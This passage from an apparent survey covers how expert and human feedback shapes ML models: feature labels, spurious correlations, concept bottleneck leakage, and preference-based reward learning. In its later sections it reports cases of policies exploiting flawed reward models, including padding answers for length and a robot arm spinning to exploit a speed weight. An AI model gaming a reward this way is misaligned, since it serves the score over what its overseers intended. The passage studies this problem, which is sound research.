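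About 40% of the features participants suggested were missing from the program's vocabulary, including phrases like "space shuttle" and combinations such as "for sale" with a dollar sign. Phrases and features with punctuation had a higher average information gain than the single words participants chose, so a system that only let them approve or reject existing features would have missed some of their best suggestions.

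The choice of algorithm mattered more once unlabelled posts were involved. Generalized expectation, Druck and colleagues' method, reached a macro-F1 of 0.823 with ten oracle features per class, but with the participants' features it did worst of the four methods tested. Das and colleagues point out that it learned only from the feature labels, and that it had worked well in earlier studies where a program suggested which words to label. Another method used the feature labels to classify unlabelled posts and trained on the results. With the participants' labels, it did worse than a classifier that ignored feature labels.

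Their own method was more robust. It classifies a post by fitting a small model in which training posts similar to that post count more, and the feature labels affect only how similar two posts appear. A bad feature label can give the wrong training posts too much influence, but it can't override the training labels directly.

An information-gain oracle isn't always a good standard, though. Its best feature for medicine was "writes", which none of the 43 people chose. Newsgroup software commonly puts a line such as "Smith writes:" above quoted text, so the word probably marks replies, which are more common in a medical discussion than among advertisements. It predicts the class in this collection but has nothing to do with medicine, so a user who wanted to classify medical articles from other sources would have been right to leave it out.

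### When the expert repeats what the model showed her

Programs often help people judge features by showing them what the model has learned. If the expert then adopts the model's estimate, a program that treats her answer as new evidence counts the same training data twice.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, corrected for this by working out what the person must have known beforehand. Let $m$ be the model's probability that a word is relevant and $q$ the probability the person gives after seeing $m$. If she combined her own knowledge with the model's estimate by Bayes' rule, the strength of her own evidence is

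$$\frac{A}{B} = \frac{q/(1-q)}{m/(1-m)}$$

Here $A$ is the probability of her private knowledge if the word is relevant, and $B$ is its probability if the word is irrelevant. In the experiment, the model gave "best" a probability of 0.89, and people who saw this answered 0.90 on average. The ratio $A/B$ is only 1.1, so the answer adds almost nothing. Treating 0.90 as independent evidence would have raised the probability to about 0.99. For "recommend", the model's estimate was 0.16 and the average answer was 0.74, which gives a ratio of 15, so people knew something about that word that the model had not learned.

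The task was to predict star ratings from reviews of kitchen products, with 824 words and phrases as features and only 500 training reviews. The analysis covered 45 of the 48 participants. Each person used sliders to judge up to 70 keywords. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the model's estimates for the other 22. The table shows the average squared error on 4,649 test reviews.

| | No feedback | Feedback used directly | Feedback after the correction |
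|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders started at zero | 1.835 | 1.749 | – |
| Sliders started at the model's estimates | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Direct feedback reduced the error by about 5%, and corrected feedback reduced it by 7%. The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people. It also lowered the average correlation between their feedback and the model's estimates from 0.46 to about zero, which is expected if the correction isolates what they knew independently.

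The method assumes that people combine the two sources of information in this way. If someone ignored the slider's starting position and independently answered 0.90 for "best", the method would wrongly discount her evidence. Ten of the 22 reported paying little attention to the model's estimates, and the correction helped them too, but less on average. The estimates may have influenced them more than they realised, or the correction may also help for some other reason.

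### Whether the order of examples matters

The order in which people see a model's successes and mistakes could also distort their feedback. An earlier study by Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw correct predictions first relied on the system too much, while those who saw errors first underestimated it. Honeycutt and colleagues found no such effect, but they looked only at people's own reports of their trust and of the model's accuracy.

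*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box around the region that a face detector had supposedly used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. There was no real detector, so the researchers could control when the mistakes appeared.

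In one experiment, 359 people each corrected a face detector's boxes on 40 images in a single session. The detector was right 60% of the time overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for one group, stayed constant for a second, and fell from 80% to 40% for a third. The participants' boxes covered on average 76%, 75% and 76% of the true face area, respectively. The order of the errors had its clearest effect on difficult images where the detector's box was wrong. On these, the corrected boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the detector's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups, so early mistakes made people slightly more sceptical of the detector.

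The other experiment had 354 participants and two sessions, with a pretend update between them. The detector's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, and everyone then saw the same second session. All three groups averaged 78% in that session, and their agreement with the detector didn't differ significantly. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a significant problem for correcting models through their explanations.

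That conclusion is well supported for this task. Image difficulty mattered far more than order, since people in the single-session experiment covered 88% of the face on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. But almost anyone can recognise a face, whereas judging a feature often takes knowledge that people lack. In Ghai's income study, participants who knew less about the task were more likely to accept wrong predictions when they also saw the model's reasons. This result is tentative, with only 12 people per group, but it suggests that an unsure expert may adopt the model's mistakes whatever the order.

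### Shortcuts that explanations don't reveal

An expert can't object to a feature she hasn't noticed or can't name. Explanations are supposed to bring such features to her attention, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do so in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

They planted a spurious feature (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images for a single class. In one dataset, the tag appeared on hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty. They kept models that clearly used the planted feature, which meant that adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class. For comparison, they trained normal models for which the figure was below 10%.

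They then examined explanations from heat maps, concept tests and influence rankings. Concept tests measure how much a prediction depends on a property the user specifies, and influence rankings list the training images that most affected the prediction. When the researchers knew what to look for, heat maps and concept tests could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur.

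An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, where a heat map can't highlight it. The explanations from normal models and from models that relied on the tag were too similar to reveal the problem reliably. Heat maps also wrongly suggested that normal models relied on a planted feature.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the three kinds of explanation helped participants detect the faulty models without a warning about possible spurious features. When participants were warned, only concept tests helped, and only for visible features.

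*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this problem and argues that some may work even when the spurious feature is unknown. The two positions are partly compatible, because an explanation can contain evidence of a shortcut that a person fails to notice.

For visible features, Adebayo and colleagues recommend starting from a suspected shortcut. To check whether a model uses a hospital tag, for example, the engineer should take images that contain the tag and get heat maps for the class the tag would indicate. Explanations are therefore a reasonable way to confirm a shortcut that an expert already suspects, but a poor way to discover one.

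### Allowing for mistakes and disagreements

One remedy is to treat the expert's feedback as a soft constraint, which the training data can outweigh, instead of a hard one. Wu and colleagues suggest this because their program applied every deletion, including mistaken ones. The best support comes from Daee and colleagues' experiment, where the model could weigh each answer against the training data, and from Das and colleagues' method, which was robust to poor feature labels. Neither study compared hard and soft versions of the same feedback, so the evidence is indirect. A soft constraint also makes the data more likely to outweigh the expert's feedback when she is right about a shortcut.

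Wu and colleagues also propose giving people more information about the model before asking them to change it. They cite a study of EluciDebug, an email sorter that explains its reasoning, in which classifiers generally improved as users gave more feedback. But they also list EluciDebug among systems without a separate development set, so some of that improvement could be overfitting. In the kitchen-review experiment, showing people the model's estimates made almost no difference until Daee and colleagues applied their correction. Showing experts more information therefore seems most useful when the program also accounts for how that information influences them. Whatever the experts see, the engineer should keep a test set that plays no part in their decisions.

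Asking several experts removes some errors. If three people each judge a feature correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Ghai recommends this kind of cross-checking but does not test it. The calculation fails when experts share a misconception or a blind spot. Radiologists who have never noticed the mark at the border will all omit it, however many are asked. As with labels, a majority vote can also override people who had good reasons to use a less common standard.

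Averaging conflicting statements can be worse than choosing one. Suppose one radiologist wants the model to ignore the scanner tag, which gives weights of (1, 0). Another accepts the weights of (0.2, 0.4) that the labels produced, because the hospital does scan its sickest patients on one machine. The average is (0.6, 0.2), which neither radiologist asked for, and the resulting model's predictions stay correct by only a small margin after the scanner swap. The two statements may not conflict if the first radiologist is thinking of other hospitals and the second is thinking of this one.

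The engineer can often resolve such a dispute by showing both radiologists an image with an opacity and a reversed tag and asking what label the model should give. If both want a positive label, this counterexample settles the weights at (1, 0), even if they describe the tag's importance differently. Asking about a case doesn't work when experts disagree about what a model is allowed to use. Two people can agree on every applicant's actual income and still disagree about whether a model should use sex to predict it, so someone with the authority to set the policy has to decide.

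## Whether the resulting models are easier to interpret

Experts can debate whether a model should use someone's sex or a scanner tag only if they can tell that it does. People call a model interpretable when they can tell, but the word covers three separate claims: that a person can read the model's structure and follow how it gets from input to answer, that the parts of the model mean what their names suggest, and that a person can predict what the model will do with a new case.

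A model can satisfy one of these without the others. The opacity model with weights (0.2, 0.4) is easy to read because it has two columns and one line of arithmetic. But if the engineer had named the tag's column "image quality", a radiologist could follow the arithmetic and still misunderstand the model, and she might expect it to work after the scanner swap.

### Editing a model that people can read

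The most readable models used in practice include *additive models*, which compute a separate contribution from each feature and add them up:

$$s = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Each $f_j$ depends on only one feature, so a program can draw it as a curve, such as predicted risk against age. In a linear model, every curve is a straight line. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* describes a system by Wang and colleagues that shows experts these curves and lets them change the weights without new data or retraining. These edits are domain-level feedback that doesn't have to be translated into a model update, because they change the model itself.

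An edit changes only what the expert specifies, which can be a drawback. Suppose the radiologist sets the tag's weight to zero in the opacity model, leaving weights of (0.2, 0). A patient with an opacity now scores 0.2 on either scanner. The sign is right, but the score is a fifth of what it should be, because nobody refitted the opacity's weight to make up for the loss. If the hospital acts only on scores above 0.5, it will miss every patient with an opacity. The edit also leaves other shortcuts in place. In the version with a faint mark at the border, the weights go from (0.11, 0.22, 0.22) to (0.11, 0, 0.22), and the patient scores −0.33 after the swap. But if the mark has its own column, the radiologist can at least see that its weight is still 0.22.

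### Building concepts from lists of features

An additive model of a hospital's records might have a thousand curves, one for each diagnosis, procedure and drug code. Nobody can take in that many, and doctors think in broader terms such as "has anxiety". Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, therefore built a model with two stages that are both short enough to read:

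$$c_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i A_{ij}x_i \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \hat y = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j W_j c_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times code $i$ appears in a patient's record, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if that code is on the list for concept $j$. A concept is present if the record contains any code on its list. The second stage gives each concept a weight $W_j$, adds up the weights of the concepts that are present, and uses $\sigma$ to turn the total into a probability.

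The user starts each list with one feature, such as the code for generalised anxiety. The program then proposes additions, which the user accepts or rejects:

1. For each feature it hasn't yet tried, the program calculates how accurate the model would be with that feature on the list.
2. It keeps the best 5% of all the features.
3. From these, it proposes the one that the user seems most likely to accept, because it occurs in much the same records as features she has accepted before.
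4. If she accepts, the program adds the feature and refits the weights of the second stage.

The user's veto matters because a feature can improve the prediction without belonging to the concept. Adding insomnia to the "anxiety" list might help predict how a psychiatric patient will fare, but the list would no longer describe anxiety.

Lage and Doshi-Velez compared this with labelling instances, where the user marks whether a concept applies to a whole record and a program learns a sparse classifier from those labels. They also tried a topic model, which groups words that often occur together, and let the user steer it by approving words. One task was to tell good restaurants from bad ones by the words in their reviews, using concepts such as "positive ambiance". The other was to predict from psychiatric records whether a patient would be prescribed an atypical antipsychotic within a year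 of a first antidepressant. The table gives accuracy on held-out data after ten proposals per concept.

| | Restaurants: concepts | Restaurants: rating | Psychiatry: concepts | Psychiatry: prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving features | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Labelling instances | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Steering a topic model | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Sparse model of the raw features | – | 0.70 | – | 0.59 |
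| Random forest | – | 0.94 | – | 0.67 |

Approving features gave much more accurate concepts than labelling instances, and slightly better final predictions. The classifiers learned from labels were also readable, but their contents were odd. The one for "positive food texture" gave high weights to "creamy" and also to "macdonalds", "shift" and "perhaps".

These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the user was simulated. The first author had written a list of features for each concept, with input from experts for the psychiatric records. The simulated user accepted any feature on the list, and the same list defined the right answer. The user therefore never made a mistake, whereas the features that real people chose in Das and colleagues' study were less than half as informative as an oracle's. Lage and Doshi-Velez did not test the method extensively with people,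 and they raise the question of how accurately people could answer.

All of the model's errors in the simulation were omissions, because every accepted feature was correct by definition and the model could never find a concept that wasn't there. A doctor reading "no anxiety" would have to remember that the list of accepted features may be incomplete, but she could check it, because the list is the model's whole definition of anxiety.

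### Concept bottleneck models

Nobody can define a bone spur by listing pixels, so a model of X-rays has to learn its concepts from examples. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a neural network into a part $g$ that predicts the concepts from the image and a part $f$ that predicts the answer from those concepts alone. One way to train both parts together is to minimise

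$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where $c_{ij}$ is a person's label for concept $j$ in image $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the answer. In *sequential* training, the engineer trains $g$ first and then trains $f$ on its predictions. In *independent* training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels instead.

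For each knee X-ray, Koh and colleagues had radiologists' grades of ten concepts, such as joint narrowing. For photographs of 200 bird species, they had labels for 112 yes-or-no attributes, but these were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If most crow photographs were labeled as having black wings, all of them were given that label. The vote turned instance-level labels into something close to a domain-level statement about crows.

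The models lost little accuracy by using the bottleneck on these tasks. The typical error on the knee scale, which runs from 0 to 3, was 0.418 with joint training and 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9%, the ordinary network 17.5%, and the independently trained model 24.0%. Training on the concepts from the start also made them easier to read from the model. When the researchers tried to read the bird attributes from inside the ordinary network, they got 9% of them wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

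A bottleneck also lets a user *intervene* by correcting a concept and seeing how the answer changes. In simulated interventions on the knee model, replacing two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Interventions also test whether the concept scores are used as labeled. If the second stage treats "bone spur" as a bone spur, the true value should improve its prediction. In a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, true values made the predictions slightly worse, so the second stage must have been using the concept scores for something else.

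Training a model to predict concepts can also make it rely less on a shortcut such as the background of a picture. Koh and colleagues pasted pictures of each bird species onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test birds wrong, and the joint bottleneck model got 48.2% wrong. Many species share an attribute like black wings, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds during training. An error rate of 48% is still very high, and Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

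### When a concept score carries other information

A bottleneck usually passes on a score for each concept instead of a plain yes or no, and a score has room for more than one message. Suppose a network gives "opacity" a score of 0.95 for patients with an opacity on the first scanner and 0.75 for those on the second. Both scores count as "present", so the concept is 100% accurate, but the second stage can tell the scanners apart. This is called *leakage*. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define one form of it as a predicted concept carrying more information about the answer than the true concept does:

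$$I(\hat C_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. In the other form, a predicted concept carries extra information about the other concepts.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give the clearest demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so the correct labels carried no information about the digit. A second network then predicted whether each digit was odd or even, using only the first network's two scores. It should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

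The first network had never been trained to tell odd from even, so it had not learned to encode that answer in its scores. But its score for "is 4" depends on how closely an image resembles a 4, and some digits resemble a 4 more than others. The score therefore carries information about which digit the image shows, and the second network learned to use it.

Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. They gave the model concept labels for only two of the numbers. If those two have the same sign, they determine the answer. Otherwise it depends on the third number, so the true concepts can't give an AUC above 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about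 0.75. Adding an unlabelled slot to the bottleneck didn't solve the problem, because the missing concept did not reliably end up there.

A user who doesn't know about leakage can draw the wrong conclusions from a model that looks transparent. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also overwrite that information, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to grade.

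The simplest remedy for leakage is to train the two stages independently and round each concept to yes or no, which limits each concept to one bit of information. Such a model has no leakage by Parisini and colleagues' definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount of information about digit images.

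Engineers can also test for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels no longer carry information about the image or the answer. If the retrained model is still accurate, it must be getting information about the answer some other way. Good scores on leakage measures can be misleading, though. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four architectures had a leakage score of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck, but only because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts.

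### The case for allowing some leakage

Experts can rarely list every concept that matters, so a strict bottleneck throws away useful information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a model should be allowed to keep that information, as long as users can still correct the concepts.

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A strict, independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A second model had 500 unnamed values in addition to the 22 concepts, and was also trained to reduce the error in its answer when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones. This model identified 73.3% of the birds, predicted the concepts about as well as the strict one, and improved more when a user corrected its concept predictions.

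Espinosa Zarlenga then compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, close to the 4.5 shared by two strict models trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, only 2.0 were the same. The model with 500 unnamed values therefore seems to use the 22 named concepts much as the strict model does.

That is good evidence that leakage needn't ruin interventions, but weaker evidence about interpretability. The five largest weights reveal little about the combined effect of 500 smaller ones. The unnamed values presumably account for much of the 26-point gain in accuracy, so a user who reads only the named concepts would miss much of what produced it. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a strict model is less accurate and its explanation is no more complete. That seems right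 for someone who mainly wants accuracy and the ability to make corrections. It is less convincing for a radiologist who wants to be sure that the model ignores chest drains, since any of the unnamed values could represent a drain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate, but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general and doesn't try to answer them.

### Concepts from language models

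Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs is expensive, so many engineers now get concept labels from models trained on images and text. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the concepts. One task was to tell men from women in portraits, using 39 other attributes such as glasses and hair colour. They measured leakage, on a scale from 0 to 1, by predicting the answer from the least relevant concepts and checking whether the model's scores for those concepts predicted it better than the true values did.

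| Source of the concept labels | F1 for the answer | AUC for the concepts | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Yes-or-no answers from LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Similarity scores from CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Objects found by Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

The most accurate models had the worst concepts, so a user who judged them by their accuracy would have no reason to doubt their explanations. An average AUC below 0.5 would normally be worse than guessing, so the differences between the rows are probably more reliable than the figures.

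The result depended on the task. Grounding DINO labeled the bird attributes with 97% precision and 90% recall, and the model trained on those labels had a concept AUC of 0.79 and almost no leakage. Current models would probably label the portraits better than these older ones did, but better labels wouldn't remove the leakage, since the model trained on people's labels leaked too.

Language models can also propose the concepts. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had a language model read clinical notes and suggest yes-or-no questions about the patient, then used the five best questions in a linear model. One task was to detect traumatic brain injury in children who came to an emergency department after a blow to the head. A team that included an emergency doctor reviewed each model and changed the instructions for the next one.

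| Model | AUC | Problem the team found | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One concept was whether the note mentioned a coma score, which reflects how staff write notes. Another, "brain bleed", came from scans that some children had already had elsewhere. | Ask only about the patient; remove children with existing results |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk. | Accept a concept only if its direction makes medical sense |
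| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other. | Give both campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | The AUCs were now 0.93 and 0.80. | None |

This study is the best evidence here that a readable model can help experts give useful domain-level feedback. The first model had the highest AUC, and a team that saw only the AUC might have kept it. Reading the concepts and their weights exposed every problem except the gap between the campuses, which took a separate test to find. But no second team reviewed an opaque model of the same data, so the study can't show how much the readable form contributed.

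Reading the names of the concepts wasn't always enough to understand the model, either. The final model included "head trauma", which surprised the team because head trauma was why the children had come. They had to look at the language model's answers to find out that about 5% of the cases had only a suspected injury and no reliable history. The linear model is transparent, but it depends on an opaque language model to answer its five questions.

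### Rating the parts of a prototype network

A *prototypical part network* classifies an image by comparing its patches with patches stored from training images, called prototypes, and adding up the similarities. Its predictions can therefore be explained with pictures instead of words. For example, it may classify a bird as a cardinal because the bird's head looks like a cardinal's head in a prototype. This structure is easy to follow, but a prototype may show a piece of sky instead of part of a bird.

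In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate prototypes from 1 to 5, mainly by how much of the highlighted region lay on the bird. Six people rated each of 700 image-prototype pairs. The researchers trained a *reward model* on 500 of these to predict which of two pairs people would rate higher, and it was right 90% of the time on the rest. They then moved poorly rated prototypes towards better patches, replaced the worst ones and retrained the network.

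Averaged over six versions of the network, the share of the strongest highlighting that fell on the bird rose from 73% to 87%. The reward model's average score also rose, from 0.47 to 0.60, but this is weaker evidence because that model had guided the changes. In one version, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 50.4% when the prototypes changed, then rose to 79.6% after retraining. Accuracy ended up slightly higher in five of the six versions and slightly lower in the other.

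The ratings were instance-level feedback about an explanation. Each rating covered a single image, which is a typical weakness of such feedback. A prototype that highlights the head of one bird and the wing of the next could get top marks both times because it always lies on the bird, even though it doesn't stand for anything a person could name. Li, Netzorg and colleagues also point out that people may mark down a prototype that responds to something useful but less obvious, such as texture.

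### Whether people predict the model better

A model with readable, well-named parts can still surprise its users, so the direct test of interpretability is to ask them to predict its output. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* describes a method by Lage and colleagues that uses this test in training. People see an explanation, the program times how long they take to predict the model's output, and the engineer then favours models that people can predict quickly.

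Most of the work on concepts and prototypes does not measure whether the resulting models are easier to interpret. Koh and colleagues used a program to make the corrections, Lage and Doshi-Velez simulated their users, and Li, Netzorg and colleagues asked people to rate highlighted regions but not to predict the network's answers.

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza et al., 2015) tested EluciDebug, an email sorter that explains its predictions and lets people correct its word features. People who used it understood the program 52% better, by the study's measure, than people who used a version with neither ability. Because the two were tested together, it is unclear how much each contributed. EluciDebug also used naive Bayes, which is simple enough for an explanation to show the actual calculation, so the result may not carry over to neural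 networks.

Giving feedback doesn't seem to produce this understanding by itself, judging by the poor expectations that Smith-Renner and colleagues found.

### Feedback to a network that stays opaque

An engineer can use an expert's statement to train an ordinary neural network, for example through an explanation penalty. This may make the network's explanations clearer, but its structure remains just as hard to interpret because nobody can read its millions of weights. Dembinsky and colleagues' results cast doubt even on the clearer explanations.

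The radiologist may not need a transparent network. If she only wants it to stop using chest drains as a shortcut, the engineer can test that directly on images with and without them. This test won't show whether the network uses some other shortcut that she hasn't thought of.

Training can also make an opaque network easier to control. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons near the end of an ordinary network and, during training, set them to the true values of 22 bird concepts while penalising errors in the answer. After training, setting those neurons to the correct values improved the network's answers. Although the network was never trained to predict the concepts, the neurons' own values predicted them with an average AUC of 0.81. A user can see how changing "black wings" affects the answer, but not what else the answer depends on.

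An expert who needs to know everything the answer depends on has to ask for a model with a readable form. How much accuracy this loses depends on how well the available concepts cover the task. Radiologists already grade knee arthritis by the ten concepts that Koh and colleagues used, and that bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Three concepts are not enough to describe why people like a restaurant, and on that task the readable model was about 16 percentage points less accurate than the random forest.

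## Comparisons, features and written principles in reward learning

People can compare two ways of explaining a diagnosis to a patient and pick the better one, even though many explanations are good and no single one is the correct label. Engineers train chatbots and some robots on such choices. They first use the choices to fit a reward model, which scores every output. Then they use reinforcement learning to train a second model, called the *policy*, to produce high-scoring outputs.

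### How choices train a reward model

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scored option a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

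Suppose a reward model scores an answer as $w_1$ times its quality plus $w_2$ times its length in hundreds of words. Answer A has a quality of 3 and 400 words, and answer B has a quality of 2 and 200 words, so A is higher by 1 in quality and 2 in length. With both weights at zero, the model gives A a probability $P = 0.5$ of being preferred. If a person then picks A, a step of gradient descent increases each weight by the learning rate times $1 - P$ times the difference in that feature. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.05 for quality and 0.1 for length. Length gains twice as much weight as quality, although the person may not have cared about length.

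Now suppose that in every pair one answer is one point better and 200 words longer than the other, and that people choose it three times out of four. These choices determine only that $w_1 + 2w_2 = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. Training that starts from zero weights ends at (0.22, 0.44), but any other weights that satisfy this equation fit the choices just as well.

| Weights (quality, length) | Chance of preferring the better answer when it is longer | The same when it is shorter |
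|---|---|---|
| (1.10, 0) | 75% | 75% |
| (0.22, 0.44) | 75% | 34% |
| (0, 0.55) | 75% | 25% |

This is the same problem as with the opacity and the scanner tag, and more pairs of the same kind won't solve it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first in the alphabet, but the Bradley–Terry formula treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

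A shortcut does more damage in a reward model than in a classifier, because training pushes the policy toward outputs that score well. The X-ray classifier failed when the hospital happened to swap its scanners, but a policy can learn to exploit a shortcut without any such outside change. With weights of (0.22, 0.44), 100 words of padding raise the score as much as two points of quality, and padding is much easier to produce. The policy will soon write answers longer than any that people compared, so the reward model will have to score answers unlike those it was trained on.

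### High test accuracy and poor behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how bad the results of learning rewards from preferences can be. The paper uses the term *reward misidentification* for a reward model that predicts held-out choices well but leads to poor behaviour when a policy optimises it.

Their main experiments used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of a jointed arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward. A program used it to choose the better movement in 52,326 pairs, so the choices contained no human error. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

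| Task | Accuracy on held-out choices | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the reinforcement learning did not cause the poor performance. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave 277 points to the policy that often failed and 124 to the one that nearly always succeeded.

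In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied. The reward model's inputs also included *distractor features*, such as joint angles and joint speeds. Good movements in the training data were slightly faster on average, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy learned to fold the arm and spin it at speeds rare or absent in the training data, which multiplied that small weight by a very large number.

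Deleting the distractors drastically improved the reaching policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers put more of them back. A domain-level statement, "ignore the speed of the joints", would have helped a great deal here. Tien and colleagues suggest asking people, where possible, which features are spurious.

The same remedy did not help with feeding, because the mistake involved a relevant feature. The true reward depends on how far the spoon is from the mouth in any direction. Nearly all the recorded movements approached from the front, so the model learned to reward moving the spoon backwards, and the policy carried it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. An expert would have had to explain how the feature affects the reward, not just that it matters. For scratching, it was not enough to delete distractors, add data or enlarge the model. Performance rose sharply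 only when the researchers gave the model a ready-made feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

Accuracy on held-out choices was consistently a poor predictor of behaviour. With noise added to the choices, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. More data did help on some tasks. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at scratching rose only from zero to 1.3%. On a simulated running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward model. The problem seems to be worst when the true reward combines several features.

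Better-chosen comparisons can also help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and goes still when the agent stops. If every recorded agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success perfectly, and a policy could earn the reward by standing still anywhere. Their method picks the recording whose rank would be most informative for the reward model, then uses a series of questions to place it in a complete ranking.

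With the same number of questions, average returns rose from 12.9 to 18.1 on the simplest task and from 8.7 to 17.7 on a task with lava to avoid, but hardly changed on two others. Each figure comes from only five runs, and Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". The method also requires an available counterexample, such as a recording in which an obstacle stops the agent before it reaches the goal.

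### Spurious features in chatbot comparisons

Robots have a short list of features that a researcher can delete one by one. For chatbot answers, somebody has to discover the features first. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven widely used sets of comparisons:

1. They turned both answers in each pair into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that summarise a text, and subtracted one from the other.
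2. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes each difference using only a few features from a larger set. Here it used about four of 32.
3. A language model looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in words. A second check removed descriptions that didn't match the feature on other pairs.
4. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

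| Source of the comparisons | Feature of an answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
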